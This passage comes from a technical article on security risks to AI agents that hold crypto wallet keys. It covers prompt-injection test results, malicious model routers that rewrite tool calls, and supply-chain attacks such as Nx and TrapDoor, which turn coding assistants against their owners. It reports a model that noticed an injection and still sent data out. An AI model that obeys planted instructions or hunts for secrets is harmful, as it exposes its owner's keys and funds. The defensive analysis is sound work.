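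Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations, but the test confirmed a stolen secret in only 12.1% of those successes, or a little under 3% of all combinations. In 64.9% of the successes, the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted, but the test didn't confirm any contact with the attacker's server. In the other 23.0%, the agent contacted the server, but the test didn't confirm that a secret had arrived.

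Vulnerability varied far more between models than between frameworks. Amazon's Nova Pro was vulnerable in 49.7% of its combinations and Claude Fable 5 in 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530, and it refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%, which is about what chance variation would produce. None contained a deliberate defence. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because of restrictions on how it runs tools, which its developers hadn't intended as protection against poisoning.

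Shaikh and Montaruli sent four vendors five disclosures about the problem, and the vendors rejected all five. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns. It missed 25 of the 45 attack scenarios and rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

### What a low success rate means

The best models have arguably come close to solving this problem. In 2025, *MCPTox* found Claude 3.7 Sonnet vulnerable to about a third of its attacks. In the November 2026 test, the rate for Claude Fable 5 was below half a percent. The tests differ, so the two figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but it is surely large. Stronger models tended to be easier to fool, but that pattern no longer holds for every model. In Zscaler's sandbox, 22 of the 26 models didn't pay.

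A low rate is less comforting if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attacker who will take any wallet could make these attempts on one agent or put the hidden instructions on a page that 100 agents read, and both would work equally well.

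Real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose that 1% of possible wordings always fool a particular model and the other 99% never do. Repeating one failed wording 100 times would achieve nothing, while trying 100 randomly chosen wordings would again have a 63% chance of including one that works. An attacker with access to the same model could also test wordings in private until one works, and then succeed on the first attempt against a real victim's agent.

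This is why the rates in published tests don't directly measure an agent's risk to its owner. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in eight combinations, and the overall rate would be 1.5% whether those eight attacks work every time or happened to work once. Attacks that work every time are worse for the owner, because an attacker who knew them wouldn't need the other 522 combinations.

Warnings help the defender more than the simple formula suggests. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, closed commercial models explicitly pointed out the injection in about 25% of runs. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 25% chance of triggering a warning instead, and that the owner blocks the attacker after the first warning. Even with unlimited planned attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then $0.01/(0.01+0.25)$, or about 4%.

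But that depends on someone reading the warnings, and an attacker can start again from a new website. A model can also recognise an attack and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a poisoned description as prompt injection and then made the call that sent the data out. Khodayari and colleagues saw this in six runs. In one kind of case, the model warned about the page's content while producing the output specified in the hidden text.

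The software developer Simon Willison argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. This slightly overstates the case, since such a filter would make a $3 scam much less profitable and would stop an attacker who gets only a few tries. His claim is closer to true for a wallet key, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem that developers solve and move on from.

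But injection may not be the main danger for most agents. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran five current models on them. For each incident, they built a second version without the hazard that the original report had blamed. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. For all five models, incidents with no attacker caused more harm than prompt injections. Of the 72 original incidents that had harmed someone in the real world, 62 had no attacker, which makes them more like Owockibot's leak than an attack through a web page.

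Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested defences that don't rely on the model's judgement. When the agent needed a user's confirmation, or when software tracked where data came from and where it was going, none of the five models caused harm. Checks that searched an action's text for known patterns were weaker, because some reworded attacks got through. Data tracking could have kept the word "marmalade" out of the comment form even if the model had followed the hidden sentence, because the software would have recorded that the word came from a private file.

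## Model routers that read and rewrite an agent's traffic

A router can copy a key or redirect a payment even if the model makes no mistakes, because everything the agent and the model send each other passes through it. Prompt injection, by contrast, works only if the model follows the attacker's text.

Developers use routers because they let an agent reach models from many companies with one API key and one bill, and can switch to another model when the first is unavailable. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a commercial service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. It also reports that LiteLLM, an open-source router that companies usually run on their own servers, has had more than 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software.

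Other developers want a discount, or live where the model's provider doesn't sell access. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes resellers who serve both groups. Anthropic has tightened its checks on who can use Claude, but people seem to have found a way around each new control.

### Why encryption doesn't hide the traffic

An owner adds a router by changing one web address in the agent's settings. The agent then opens its encrypted connection to the router instead of to the model's provider. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider, and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The response comes back the same way, so the router can read it too. None of this requires breaking the encryption or forging a certificate, because the agent is set to connect to the router.

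In the failed trade described earlier, the model printed the environment variables, which put the key in its context, so a router would receive the key with the next request. The variable's name, EVM_PRIVATE_KEY, makes the key easy to find with a text search. The router can save a copy and forward the request unchanged, so the owner would notice nothing.

An agent's traffic may also pass through more than one router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post on router security, repeats an example in which a developer buys model access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. That reseller gets it from a larger reseller, which uses OpenRouter to reach the company running the model. All four can read the key, although the developer chose only the Taobao reseller.

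A router can also change an agent's actions by rewriting the model's responses. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay a supplier 0.5 ETH. The model returns a request to use the payment tool, with the supplier's address as the recipient. The router replaces that address with the router operator's and passes the request on. The request is still correctly formatted, so the agent's wallet code signs and broadcasts the payment.

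The signature doesn't prevent this, because it only protects the recipient's address from changes made after the wallet signs, and the router changed the address before that. The router could also hide the swap from the model by restoring the supplier's address in the payment record included in the agent's next request. The model's report to the owner would then name the supplier as the recipient of the money.

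### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for such routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases.

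The researchers also exposed planted credentials to the routers. Some were AWS canary credentials, which are monitored logins for Amazon's cloud service that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Another was the private key to an Ethereum address holding a little ETH.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
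| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted Ethereum key | 0 | 1 |

The theft cost the researchers less than $50, but it is direct evidence that sending a wallet key through a router can lead to the wallet being emptied. On April 10, Chaofan Shou, one of the researchers, wrote on X that a router had drained a client's $500,000 wallet. The post, reproduced in MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge*, names neither the router nor the wallet, and the decoy theft doesn't confirm its claim.

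About 2% of the routers altered tool calls, and this is a minimum because others may have done so only under conditions that the researchers never met. One of the two conditional routers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests, so a short test would have missed it. The other acted only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go programming project in "YOLO mode", where it carried out tool calls without asking a person. A test with a Python project would have missed that router.

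The credential counts are minimums too, because Liu and colleagues could detect a stolen credential only if somebody used it. An operator who saved the Ethereum key but left the small balance alone would have looked honest. The counts also don't show who stole a key, since if one router forwarded its traffic to another, either operator could have taken it.

The results are weak evidence on whether paying for a router makes it safer. None of the 28 paid routers led to the use of a planted AWS credential, compared with 17 of the 400 free ones. But if both groups had the same true rate, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time.

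The results are even weaker evidence about well-known services, because most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues didn't test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, and they left out company and invitation-only routers. OpenRouter's operators could read a key in the same way, but a business with a public reputation has more to lose than an anonymous seller on Taobao.

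In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 services in November from a more respectable part of the market, with English interfaces and payment by credit card or PayPal. The researchers confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses, although four services returned tool calls when the request had told the model not to use tools. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units in which providers measure text) than the official service did for the same request. The researchers couldn't tell whether these services had added hidden instructions to the prompt or only inflated the count.

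This doesn't contradict the earlier findings. Even if 2% of these services altered responses, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also didn't test for credential theft, and they sent single requests instead of running an agent, so they wouldn't have triggered a router that waits for an unattended session.

### Traffic that reached the researchers by itself

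Liu and colleagues also showed that an honest operator can expose its customers. Some resellers get access to models through leaked API keys or other people's poorly secured routers, and the researchers offered both.

The researchers first leaked one of their own OpenAI API keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. People used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several credentials. The researchers couldn't always tell from the logs whether a router operator or someone unrelated had picked up the key. In either case, people were sending private work through strangers' account.

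For the second study, the researchers set up decoy routers with weak passwords or known flaws on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, many of them probably automated scans. Some operators then began sending traffic through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

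In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without human approval. The researchers could have run commands on the machines running these agents by altering a single response, without the tricks the two conditional routers used. They didn't, and kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers. The users had no practical way to know that their traffic was passing through a decoy.

The 401 sessions are 91% of the total, but this isn't an estimate for Codex users in general. Everyone in the sample reached a model through a chain of routers that included a badly secured one, and such people may be less careful than most. The 99 credentials were of various kinds and may not include any wallet keys.

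### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

A company that runs LiteLLM on its own server doesn't have to trust an outside router operator, such as an anonymous reseller, but it still has to trust the software. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on October 21, 2026, the project's own release system built, signed and published a version containing malware.

The attack began on May 27, when somebody uploaded a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, the project's system for running AI agents. This key was a password for a service, not a wallet key. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

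On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub access token because its agents needed to propose code changes there. The token belonged to the organisation's owner and carried all of the owner's rights. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens as well.

A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish updates faster, letting any two engineers approve a release. The attacker pointed the release system at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other.

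The malicious version was on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, for about an hour and 45 minutes. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites the security company Wiz's estimate that it was downloaded 49,000 times. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Container images, which package the software with everything it needs to run, carried the malware for about two and a half hours.

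The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if nobody had opened LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) lists cloud logins, saved browser passwords and the login files of Codex and Claude among its targets. The malware also tried to read the database where a LiteLLM router stores its customers' keys for model providers. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was checking which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could run, so the known follow-up was aimed at free computing. But the malware also installed tools for running further commands, which the attacker could have used to open a .env file containing a wallet key.

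The malware in an earlier compromise, in March, collected cryptocurrency wallets among other things, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. In its *Security Update* on the attack, LiteLLM said it suspected that somebody had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, possibly with credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner.

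A non-malicious router can also leak keys through its logs. During the October investigation, LiteLLM noticed that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in the text passing through the router, which would save the token if it logged responses. LiteLLM first thought the attacker had found the engineers' tokens this way, but later withdrew that explanation. The logging risk remains, and it also applies to any wallet key an agent prints.

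### Checks, logs, sealed hardware and signatures

The simplest defence is to connect directly to the model's provider. An owner who needs a router can check tool calls before the agent carries them out, but can't compare them with what the model originally sent. Liu and colleagues tested a policy gate, which blocks commands that download from websites or install packages that aren't on approved lists. The owner has to keep these lists up to date. The gate stopped all 1,000 simulated attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. When the simulated attacker knew about the gate and put the malicious file on an approved website, the gate failed every time.

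They also tried software that flags unusual-looking tool calls. It caught 89% of simple attacks but only about half of the disguised ones, and it flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every 200 harmless calls. Tuning it to flag only 1% of harmless calls cut its detection rate for simple attacks to 43.5%.

Fu and colleagues tested how agents handle altered responses by writing 400 malicious tool calls and delivering them through a router to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without added defences, the agents stopped none of the attacks. A list of permitted actions and a review by a second model each helped, but neither was enough. The review is weak because, in the subtler attacks, the router also rewrote the first model's explanation to match the malicious action, so the second model received a consistent response.

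A log can show afterwards which sessions used a bad router, though it can't stop an attack. Liu and colleagues' version needs only about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. A wallet owner would mainly use the log to check whether the key was ever in the traffic. The log should record that without storing the key itself, or attackers could steal the key from the log too.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a router, AEGIS, that prevents its operator from reading the traffic. AEGIS handles the text inside an enclave, a part of the processor that the rest of the computer can't read. The hardware produces a signed statement containing a hash of the program in the enclave, and the agent's computer sends nothing until it has checked that the hash matches the one it expects. The operator can still manage accounts and billing, but sees only details such as the length and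 timing of messages.

In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked both copying and rewriting, and added about six milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer. Adoption is a larger obstacle, because the operator must install it and somebody must check that the enclave program behind the hash is not malicious. That check is feasible because the program is only 851 lines long. The design also relies on the hardware being sound, and it does not cover attacks that infer secrets from the processor's physical behaviour. The company running the model still receives any key in the context.

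Liu and colleagues would prefer the model's provider to sign each response. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its inputs and a fresh number chosen by the agent, so that a router couldn't reuse an old response. If a router changed the supplier's address in a payment, the signature would no longer match and the agent could refuse to pay. In April, they knew of no major provider that offered this, and an owner can't add it alone.

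Signed responses wouldn't protect a key in the traffic, because the router reads the request before the provider signs anything. If the signature covered only those fields, the router could also steal a payment by changing the supplier's address in the owner's request before it reached the model. The model's response would then direct the payment to the thief, and the provider's signature would be valid because the response was exactly what the model had written. To catch this, the signature would have to cover the request as well.

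## Malicious packages: PromptMink, Injective, Nx and TrapDoor

A router can steal only what an agent sends through it, but a malicious package runs on the owner's machine and can take a key that has never appeared in a message. Packages in recent attacks searched for stored secrets, copied a key while a wallet was loading it, or used the victim's AI assistant to look for files worth stealing. Deleting the .env file defeats a search of the disk but doesn't stop a package that copies the key during use.

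### PromptMink, a clean package that brings in a malicious one

On February 28, 2026, the developers of openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous trading agent apparently built for a hackathon, added a package called @solana-launchpad/sdk. The commit lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. The package offered functions for the Solana blockchain and contained no malicious code itself. However, it depended on @validate-sdk/v2, which looked like a tool for checking data but stole secrets. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, traces both packages to a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink.

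The title is a little unfair to Claude. Claude helped add the bait package, which brought in the stealer as a transitive dependency. To notice the stealer, a reviewer would have had to read the bait's list of dependencies, where it appeared among well-known packages with millions of downloads. The commit record also doesn't show whether Claude or the person working with it chose the bait package.

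Splitting the attack between two packages made it hard to shut down. ReversingLabs detected the campaign's first stealer, @hash-validator/v2, in late September 2025, and npm removed it on October 7. That day, the attackers uploaded the same code as @validate-sdk/v2, with the same version number, and then released a new version of the bait that pointed to it. On November 20, another security company, JFrog, published a report on part of the campaign, and the attackers replaced the stealer behind a different bait package that day. The bait packages stayed online throughout and kept any reputation they had built. One of them, @solana-launchpad/sdk, was harmless until its third version, when the attackers added a stealer.

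The early stealer searched the folder the program was running in and its subfolders for files ending in .env or .json, and uploaded what it found. This search is crude but well suited to agents, because owners keep wallet keys in .env files and Solana's command-line tools save a private key as a .json file.

Later versions searched home folders or entire drives, looked for file names related to cryptocurrency, and eventually uploaded whole projects with their source code. They also installed the attackers' login key, first on Linux and later on Windows, which let the attackers return to the machine even if the owner had deleted the package.

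The attackers also kept changing how they hid the code. In February, @validate-sdk/v2 grew from about 5 kilobytes to 85 megabytes because they packed the stealer inside a full copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. An npm package doesn't need its own copy of Node, and the size was conspicuous. By late March they had rewritten the stealer in another language, Rust, which made it much smaller.

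Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages, and the campaign was still running when Pezo's report appeared at the end of April. The company attributes PromptMink to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group it had already linked to fake job interviews in which the coding test installed malware. Its evidence is that the attackers used the same hosting service and similar server addresses as in the group's earlier work, and again concentrated on cryptocurrency tools and spent months developing a single package. Anyone could imitate one of these habits, but the combination makes the attribution fairly convincing.

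Pezo writes that the malware gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds, but doesn't document a theft, name a victim who lost money, or trace any payment to the attackers. It is also unclear whether the hackathon agent ever held anything worth stealing.

### Whether the attackers were aiming at AI agents

Pezo suggests that the real targets "might have been" AI coding agents searching for a package that fits their task. Elsewhere the report makes the stronger claim that the group's packages fooled coding agents more successfully than they fooled people. The suggestion is plausible, but the report gives no figures for the comparison.

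The first piece of evidence is that the packages came with long README files (the description a developer sees first) full of claims about how well the packages worked. The second is that the two users ReversingLabs identified both involved AI. One was the trading agent, and the other was a bot called Zora. On Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, Zora wrote that it had created a memecoin and that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed.

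But ReversingLabs could find agents more easily than people. A coding assistant may sign its commits, and a bot on Moltbook announces what it has installed, while a person who installs a package usually tells nobody. We can therefore infer very little from two cases about how many people also installed the packages. The READMEs are ambiguous too, because a language model might write a boastful description regardless of who was going to read it. The attackers evidently used a model to write much of this material, since one README still contained the model's question about whether to obfuscate the README too.

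Pezo also makes the better argument that attackers can test a lure on a model before they publish it, which they can't do in the same way with a human victim. They could ask a public model to build a token-launching bot, see which package it picked, rewrite their own README, and repeat this until the model picked theirs. The report doesn't show that the PromptMink attackers did this, but others may be trying something similar. In August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon believed attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems, though Amazon was discussing a different North Korean group.

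Whether the attackers meant to target agents or people hardly matters to an owner. An agent that chooses packages by their descriptions can install a malicious one written for people, and it may do so when nobody is watching.

### Searching by name

A fake package from July 2026 searched more selectively. It was one of 25 that an attacker published on the same day, according to OSV's *Malicious code in @wagni_bot/web3-agent (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. The description called it an unofficial kit for "web3-agent", but importing it returned only an empty object. All the malicious code was in a script that npm ran during installation.

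The script kept environment variables whose names contained PRIVATE, SECRET, TOKEN, KEY, PASSWORD, MNEMONIC, SEED, WALLET or AWS. The variable in elizaOS's instructions, EVM_PRIVATE_KEY, matches both PRIVATE and KEY. A seed phrase stored as MNEMONIC also matches, though Codex's filter for sensitive variables would miss it.

A variable with an unrelated name would get past this list, but the script also searched the contents of files for private keys and seed phrases. Seed phrases are easy to recognise because wallets normally take the words from a fixed public list of 2,048. PromptMink's stealer took the whole .env file, whatever the variables were called.

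Loading the key only when the agent starts gives some protection against the first part of this search. An install script inherits its environment variables from npm, which inherits them from the terminal, so they don't include a key that the agent later reads from a file. The file is still on the disk, however. Many build servers and cloud hosts also give the secrets to every command they run, so an install script there could read the key immediately.

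Attackers also alter genuine packages, so avoiding unfamiliar ones isn't enough. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, September 2026) describes such an attack on MemOS, open-source software that gives AI agents long-term memory. The altered packages, one of them a plugin for OpenClaw, installed programs that sent developers' secrets to the attackers.

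### Injective and the moment a wallet loads its key

Injective is a blockchain for finance, and its developers publish an official npm package for building wallets, trading bots and other software. On July 8, 2026, an attacker added a key stealer to the package. The changes came from a trusted developer's GitHub account, but Datadog Security Labs' *Not-so-anonymous telemetry* (2026) found that they were made on a computer set to a time zone the developer had never used. Somebody else had probably taken over the account.

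Wallet software must at some point turn the owner's secret into a key that can sign, however that secret is stored, so the stealer did not need to search for it. The Injective package has one function that accepts a seed phrase and another that accepts a private key. The attacker added a line to each that passed the secret to a new function, which was labeled in its comments as anonymous usage statistics. The new function waited two seconds in case the program loaded more wallets, then sent the collected secrets to a web address that looked like part of Injective's network. The original functions still produced the correct key, so the wallet worked normally.

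The altered package would copy the seed phrase when the agent passed it in, so deleting the .env file or encrypting the disk would not have helped. An owner who kept the phrase in a password manager and pasted it in each time the agent started would still have exposed it. The owner would have been safe only if the package never received the key, for instance because a separate signer held it.

Creating a new wallet with the package was no safer, because the package generated a seed phrase and passed it to the altered function, so the attacker could receive the phrase before the owner did (Benamou, 2026, *Injective SDK Compromise*). An owner who suspected a leak and moved the funds to a new wallet created with the same package would have exposed that wallet too.

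Benamou also found that the stealer could take keys in more cases than it first appeared. The line that copied private keys worked only on keys supplied as text, not as raw bytes, but some other parts of the package converted bytes to text before calling the altered function. The component that broadcasts transactions could also call the function, so a developer could lose a key without calling the function directly. The stealer sent the stolen secrets in a part of the web request that companies often log for troubleshooting, so copies may remain in the victims' own logs.

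In January, a similar attack compromised official packages of the cryptocurrency exchange dYdX. The Hacker News' *Compromised dYdX npm and PyPI Packages Deliver Wallet Stealers and RAT Malware* (2026) reports that the altered JavaScript version stole seed phrases during normal use. The Python version also gave the attackers remote control of the machine as soon as a program imported it.

### How many people the Injective attack reached

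The malicious version was the newest one for about 49 minutes. Zanki (2026), in *Compromised Injective SDK npm Package Exfiltrates Wallet Keys and Mnemonics*, cites npm's count of 310 downloads and considers the impact relatively insignificant. OX Security's much larger figure, 112,378, is the combined download count of 87 packages that depend on Injective's. It indicates how far the attack might have spread, but most of those downloads did not involve the malicious version.

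We can't tell how many people lost a key, even from the figure of 310 downloads. As with LiteLLM, automated systems probably made many of the downloads, and a downloaded copy did nothing until a program used it to load or create a wallet, so there could have been no victims. But npm's counter doesn't include copies that companies fetched from their own caches, and npm was still offering the malicious version, with only a warning attached, when Zanki wrote.

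It is also uncertain who received the secrets. Likhith (2026), in *Injective npm Supply Chain Attack*, writes that the secrets went to a server the attacker controlled. Zanki writes that the address belonged to Injective's own public infrastructure, which the attacker used to make the traffic blend in. If Zanki is right, the attacker must have had some way to read what arrived there. Neither Likhith nor Zanki identifies anyone who lost money.

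### Nx and the assistants already on the machine

Nx is a tool for building software, with several million downloads a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of it. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025), a report from the security company Socket, calls this one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to use the victims' AI tools.

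An install script first collected the environment variables and the developer's GitHub and npm tokens. It then checked whether the machine had the Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line assistant. If it found one, it started the assistant with the option that skips permission requests and told it to search for files. Early versions specified wallets, private keys and .env files, while later ones specified text and configuration files more broadly.

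The assistant only had to write a list of file locations. The script then opened the files and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where anyone could read them.

Ordinary code can search for wallet files, as PromptMink's did. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that using an assistant made the Nx attack more flexible and perhaps harder to detect. A scanner that looks for code opening wallet folders would find a prompt in plain English instead. However, the attack then works only if the assistant is installed, is logged in and does not refuse the request.

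Wiz studied data from more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. About half of the victims had at least one assistant, most often Claude. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs, and Gemini refused less often. Many more runs failed for mundane reasons, such as accounts that had run out of credit. Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because it wasn't allowed to look outside the current folder. In many other cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

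The assistants helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files uploaded this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, mostly for AI and cloud services, and Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 working secrets, so the conventional part of the script stole nearly all of them.

McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, reran the attackers' requests on a test machine. The attackers had revised the wording several times within about two hours. The results depended on the assistant, the wording and sometimes chance. One assistant always refused a request that another always carried out, and some requests worked on one attempt but failed on the next. McCarty reports very large numbers of files "with potential credentials", but the assistants had selected most of them by name or type,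 so the great majority were probably harmless. The tests used 2025 models, and current ones may behave differently.

Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories containing them. The attackers used some to make over 6,700 private repositories public, along with any secrets inside. GitHub then cancelled the tokens in bulk, after which about 5% still worked, but wallet keys can't be cancelled this way.

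### TrapDoor and instructions that stay behind

In May 2026, a campaign called TrapDoor spread malicious packages through npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the main site for Rust packages. The Hacker News (2026) counted more than 34 packages and 384 versions, aimed at developers working on cryptocurrency and AI. The packages used ordinary code to steal wallets, login keys and environment variables.

According to Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), the npm packages also planted files named CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules. Developers use these files to give standing instructions to the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor, such as which style to follow in a project. The planted files contained hidden instructions encoded in zero-width characters, which are invisible on the screen but remain in the text the model receives.

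Nx's malware started an assistant once, during installation. With TrapDoor, the developer starts the assistant, which reads the malicious files again in each new session, so an instruction that fails once may work later. The instruction also appears in a file that normally contains the owner's instructions, so there is less reason to distrust it than a sentence on a stranger's web page.

Deleting the package doesn't delete these files. If the developer commits one to a shared repository, colleagues' assistants will read it too, even on machines that never had the package. A colleague who reviews the change may see nothing suspicious unless their editor displays invisible characters.

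It is unclear whether any assistant obeyed the instructions, and there seems to be no public count for TrapDoor comparable to Wiz's for Nx. An assistant that ignored them didn't necessarily protect the victim, because the same campaign included an ordinary stealer that worked without the assistant.

The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reported in October on a newer attack from inside the machines that run AI agents, in which packages from a fake start-up programme redirected the agents' requests to the attackers' own services. This puts the attackers in the position of a malicious router, even though the agent's owner never chose to use one.

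### Pinned versions, delays and blocked install scripts

A project can accept any compatible new version of a package, or it can pin one exact version. Developers usually pin with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. A team can also refuse a new version until it has been public for a set time, or stop packages from running scripts during installation. Each of these precautions would have stopped some of the attacks.

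| Attack | Lockfile made before the attack | Waiting one day | Blocking install scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMink | No, because the project was adding a new package | No, because the stealer had been on npm for months | No, because the code ran when a program loaded the package |
| Fake web3-agent | No, because the victim was adding a new package | Only if the installer then checked a list of known malware | Yes |
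| Injective | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nx | Yes for the project itself, but not for an editor extension | Yes | Yes |

Pinning worked best against Injective. OX Security notes that projects with an unpinned version pulled in the malicious update automatically. The attacker also released new versions of 17 related Injective packages, each of which required the exact malicious version of the main package. A project that pinned only the main package and let one of the others update would still have installed the stealer as a transitive dependency. A complete lockfile prevents this because it fixes the versions of all the packages.

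The Nx attack got around lockfiles in another way. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (2025) reports that an extension for the VS Code editor installed the malicious versions automatically. A developer who had pinned every dependency in the project could still run the malware by opening the editor. The next day, the Nx team released a version of the extension without this feature.

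A lockfile does not protect against a malicious package that an agent has just chosen. It records whatever version the agent installed, so everyone else on the project installs the same one.

Of the three, waiting a day seems to give the most protection for the effort. Benamou says JFrog customers who refused very new versions were fully protected from the Injective attack. JFrog sells the product that enforces this rule, but the timing supports the claim. The clean Injective version came out after 49 minutes, and npm removed the malicious Nx versions after about four hours.

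The wait helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. PromptMink's stealer had been available since October when the trading agent installed it in February. TrapDoor's first packages may also have got past a one-day rule, because Phoenix dates them to May 19, three days before the earliest activity that The Hacker News reported. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

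Blocking install scripts would have made the fake web3-agent package harmless, since it had no other working code. npm 12 now blocks them by default. Benamou expects attackers to respond by moving their code to where it runs during normal use. Within a week of the Injective attack, Microsoft (2026) found malicious code that ran when a program imported packages from AsyncAPI, a widely used set of developer tools. This fits Benamou's prediction but is weak evidence that attackers were responding to npm's change, because those behind the dYdX packages had used the same approach in January.

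npm can attach a signed record, called provenance, showing which repository and build system produced a release. The malicious Nx versions had none. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, that the missing provenance helped the team recognise them, but npm doesn't block packages without it, so people installed them anyway. The team then stopped using publishing tokens and let npm accept releases directly from its build system.

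Injective already worked that way. The attacker needed only permission to change the repository, and the project's own system built and published the malicious version with valid provenance. The project's automatic checks rejected the first attempt, but only because the code was badly formatted. The Nx team had also begun requiring a person to approve each release with a second login factor, which might have stopped the Injective attacker.

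A simpler check would have worked for PromptMink. Pezo recommends that coding agents look up a package in a database of known malware before installing it, and promotes ReversingLabs' own free service for this. The recommendation is self-interested, but the company says its findings on @validate-sdk/v2 had been on that site since the package's release. The lookup would have to include transitive dependencies, since the package the agent chose was clean. It also can't catch malware that nobody has reported yet.

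An owner who discovers a malicious package too late has to assume that the thief has every key the package could reach. After the January attack, dYdX told users to isolate the affected machine and move their funds to a new wallet from a clean machine. A clean machine is essential because malware on the old one could copy the new key too.

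## How leaked keys are swept automatically

An owner who tries to move funds to a new wallet after a leak, as dYdX advised its users to do in January, may be too late because sweepers run all day and act quickly. The theft isn't permanent until finality, the point after which a blockchain's rules no longer let anyone undo a transaction in normal operation.

Suppose an agent uploads its .env file to a public GitHub repository, and the key in the file controls 0.5 ETH and 200 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar. A bot watching for new commits downloads the file and extracts every string of 64 hexadecimal characters. Nearly any such string works as a private key, so the bot computes the matching address for each one and looks up its balance on the public ledger. If a string is actually a transaction hash, its address will almost certainly be empty.

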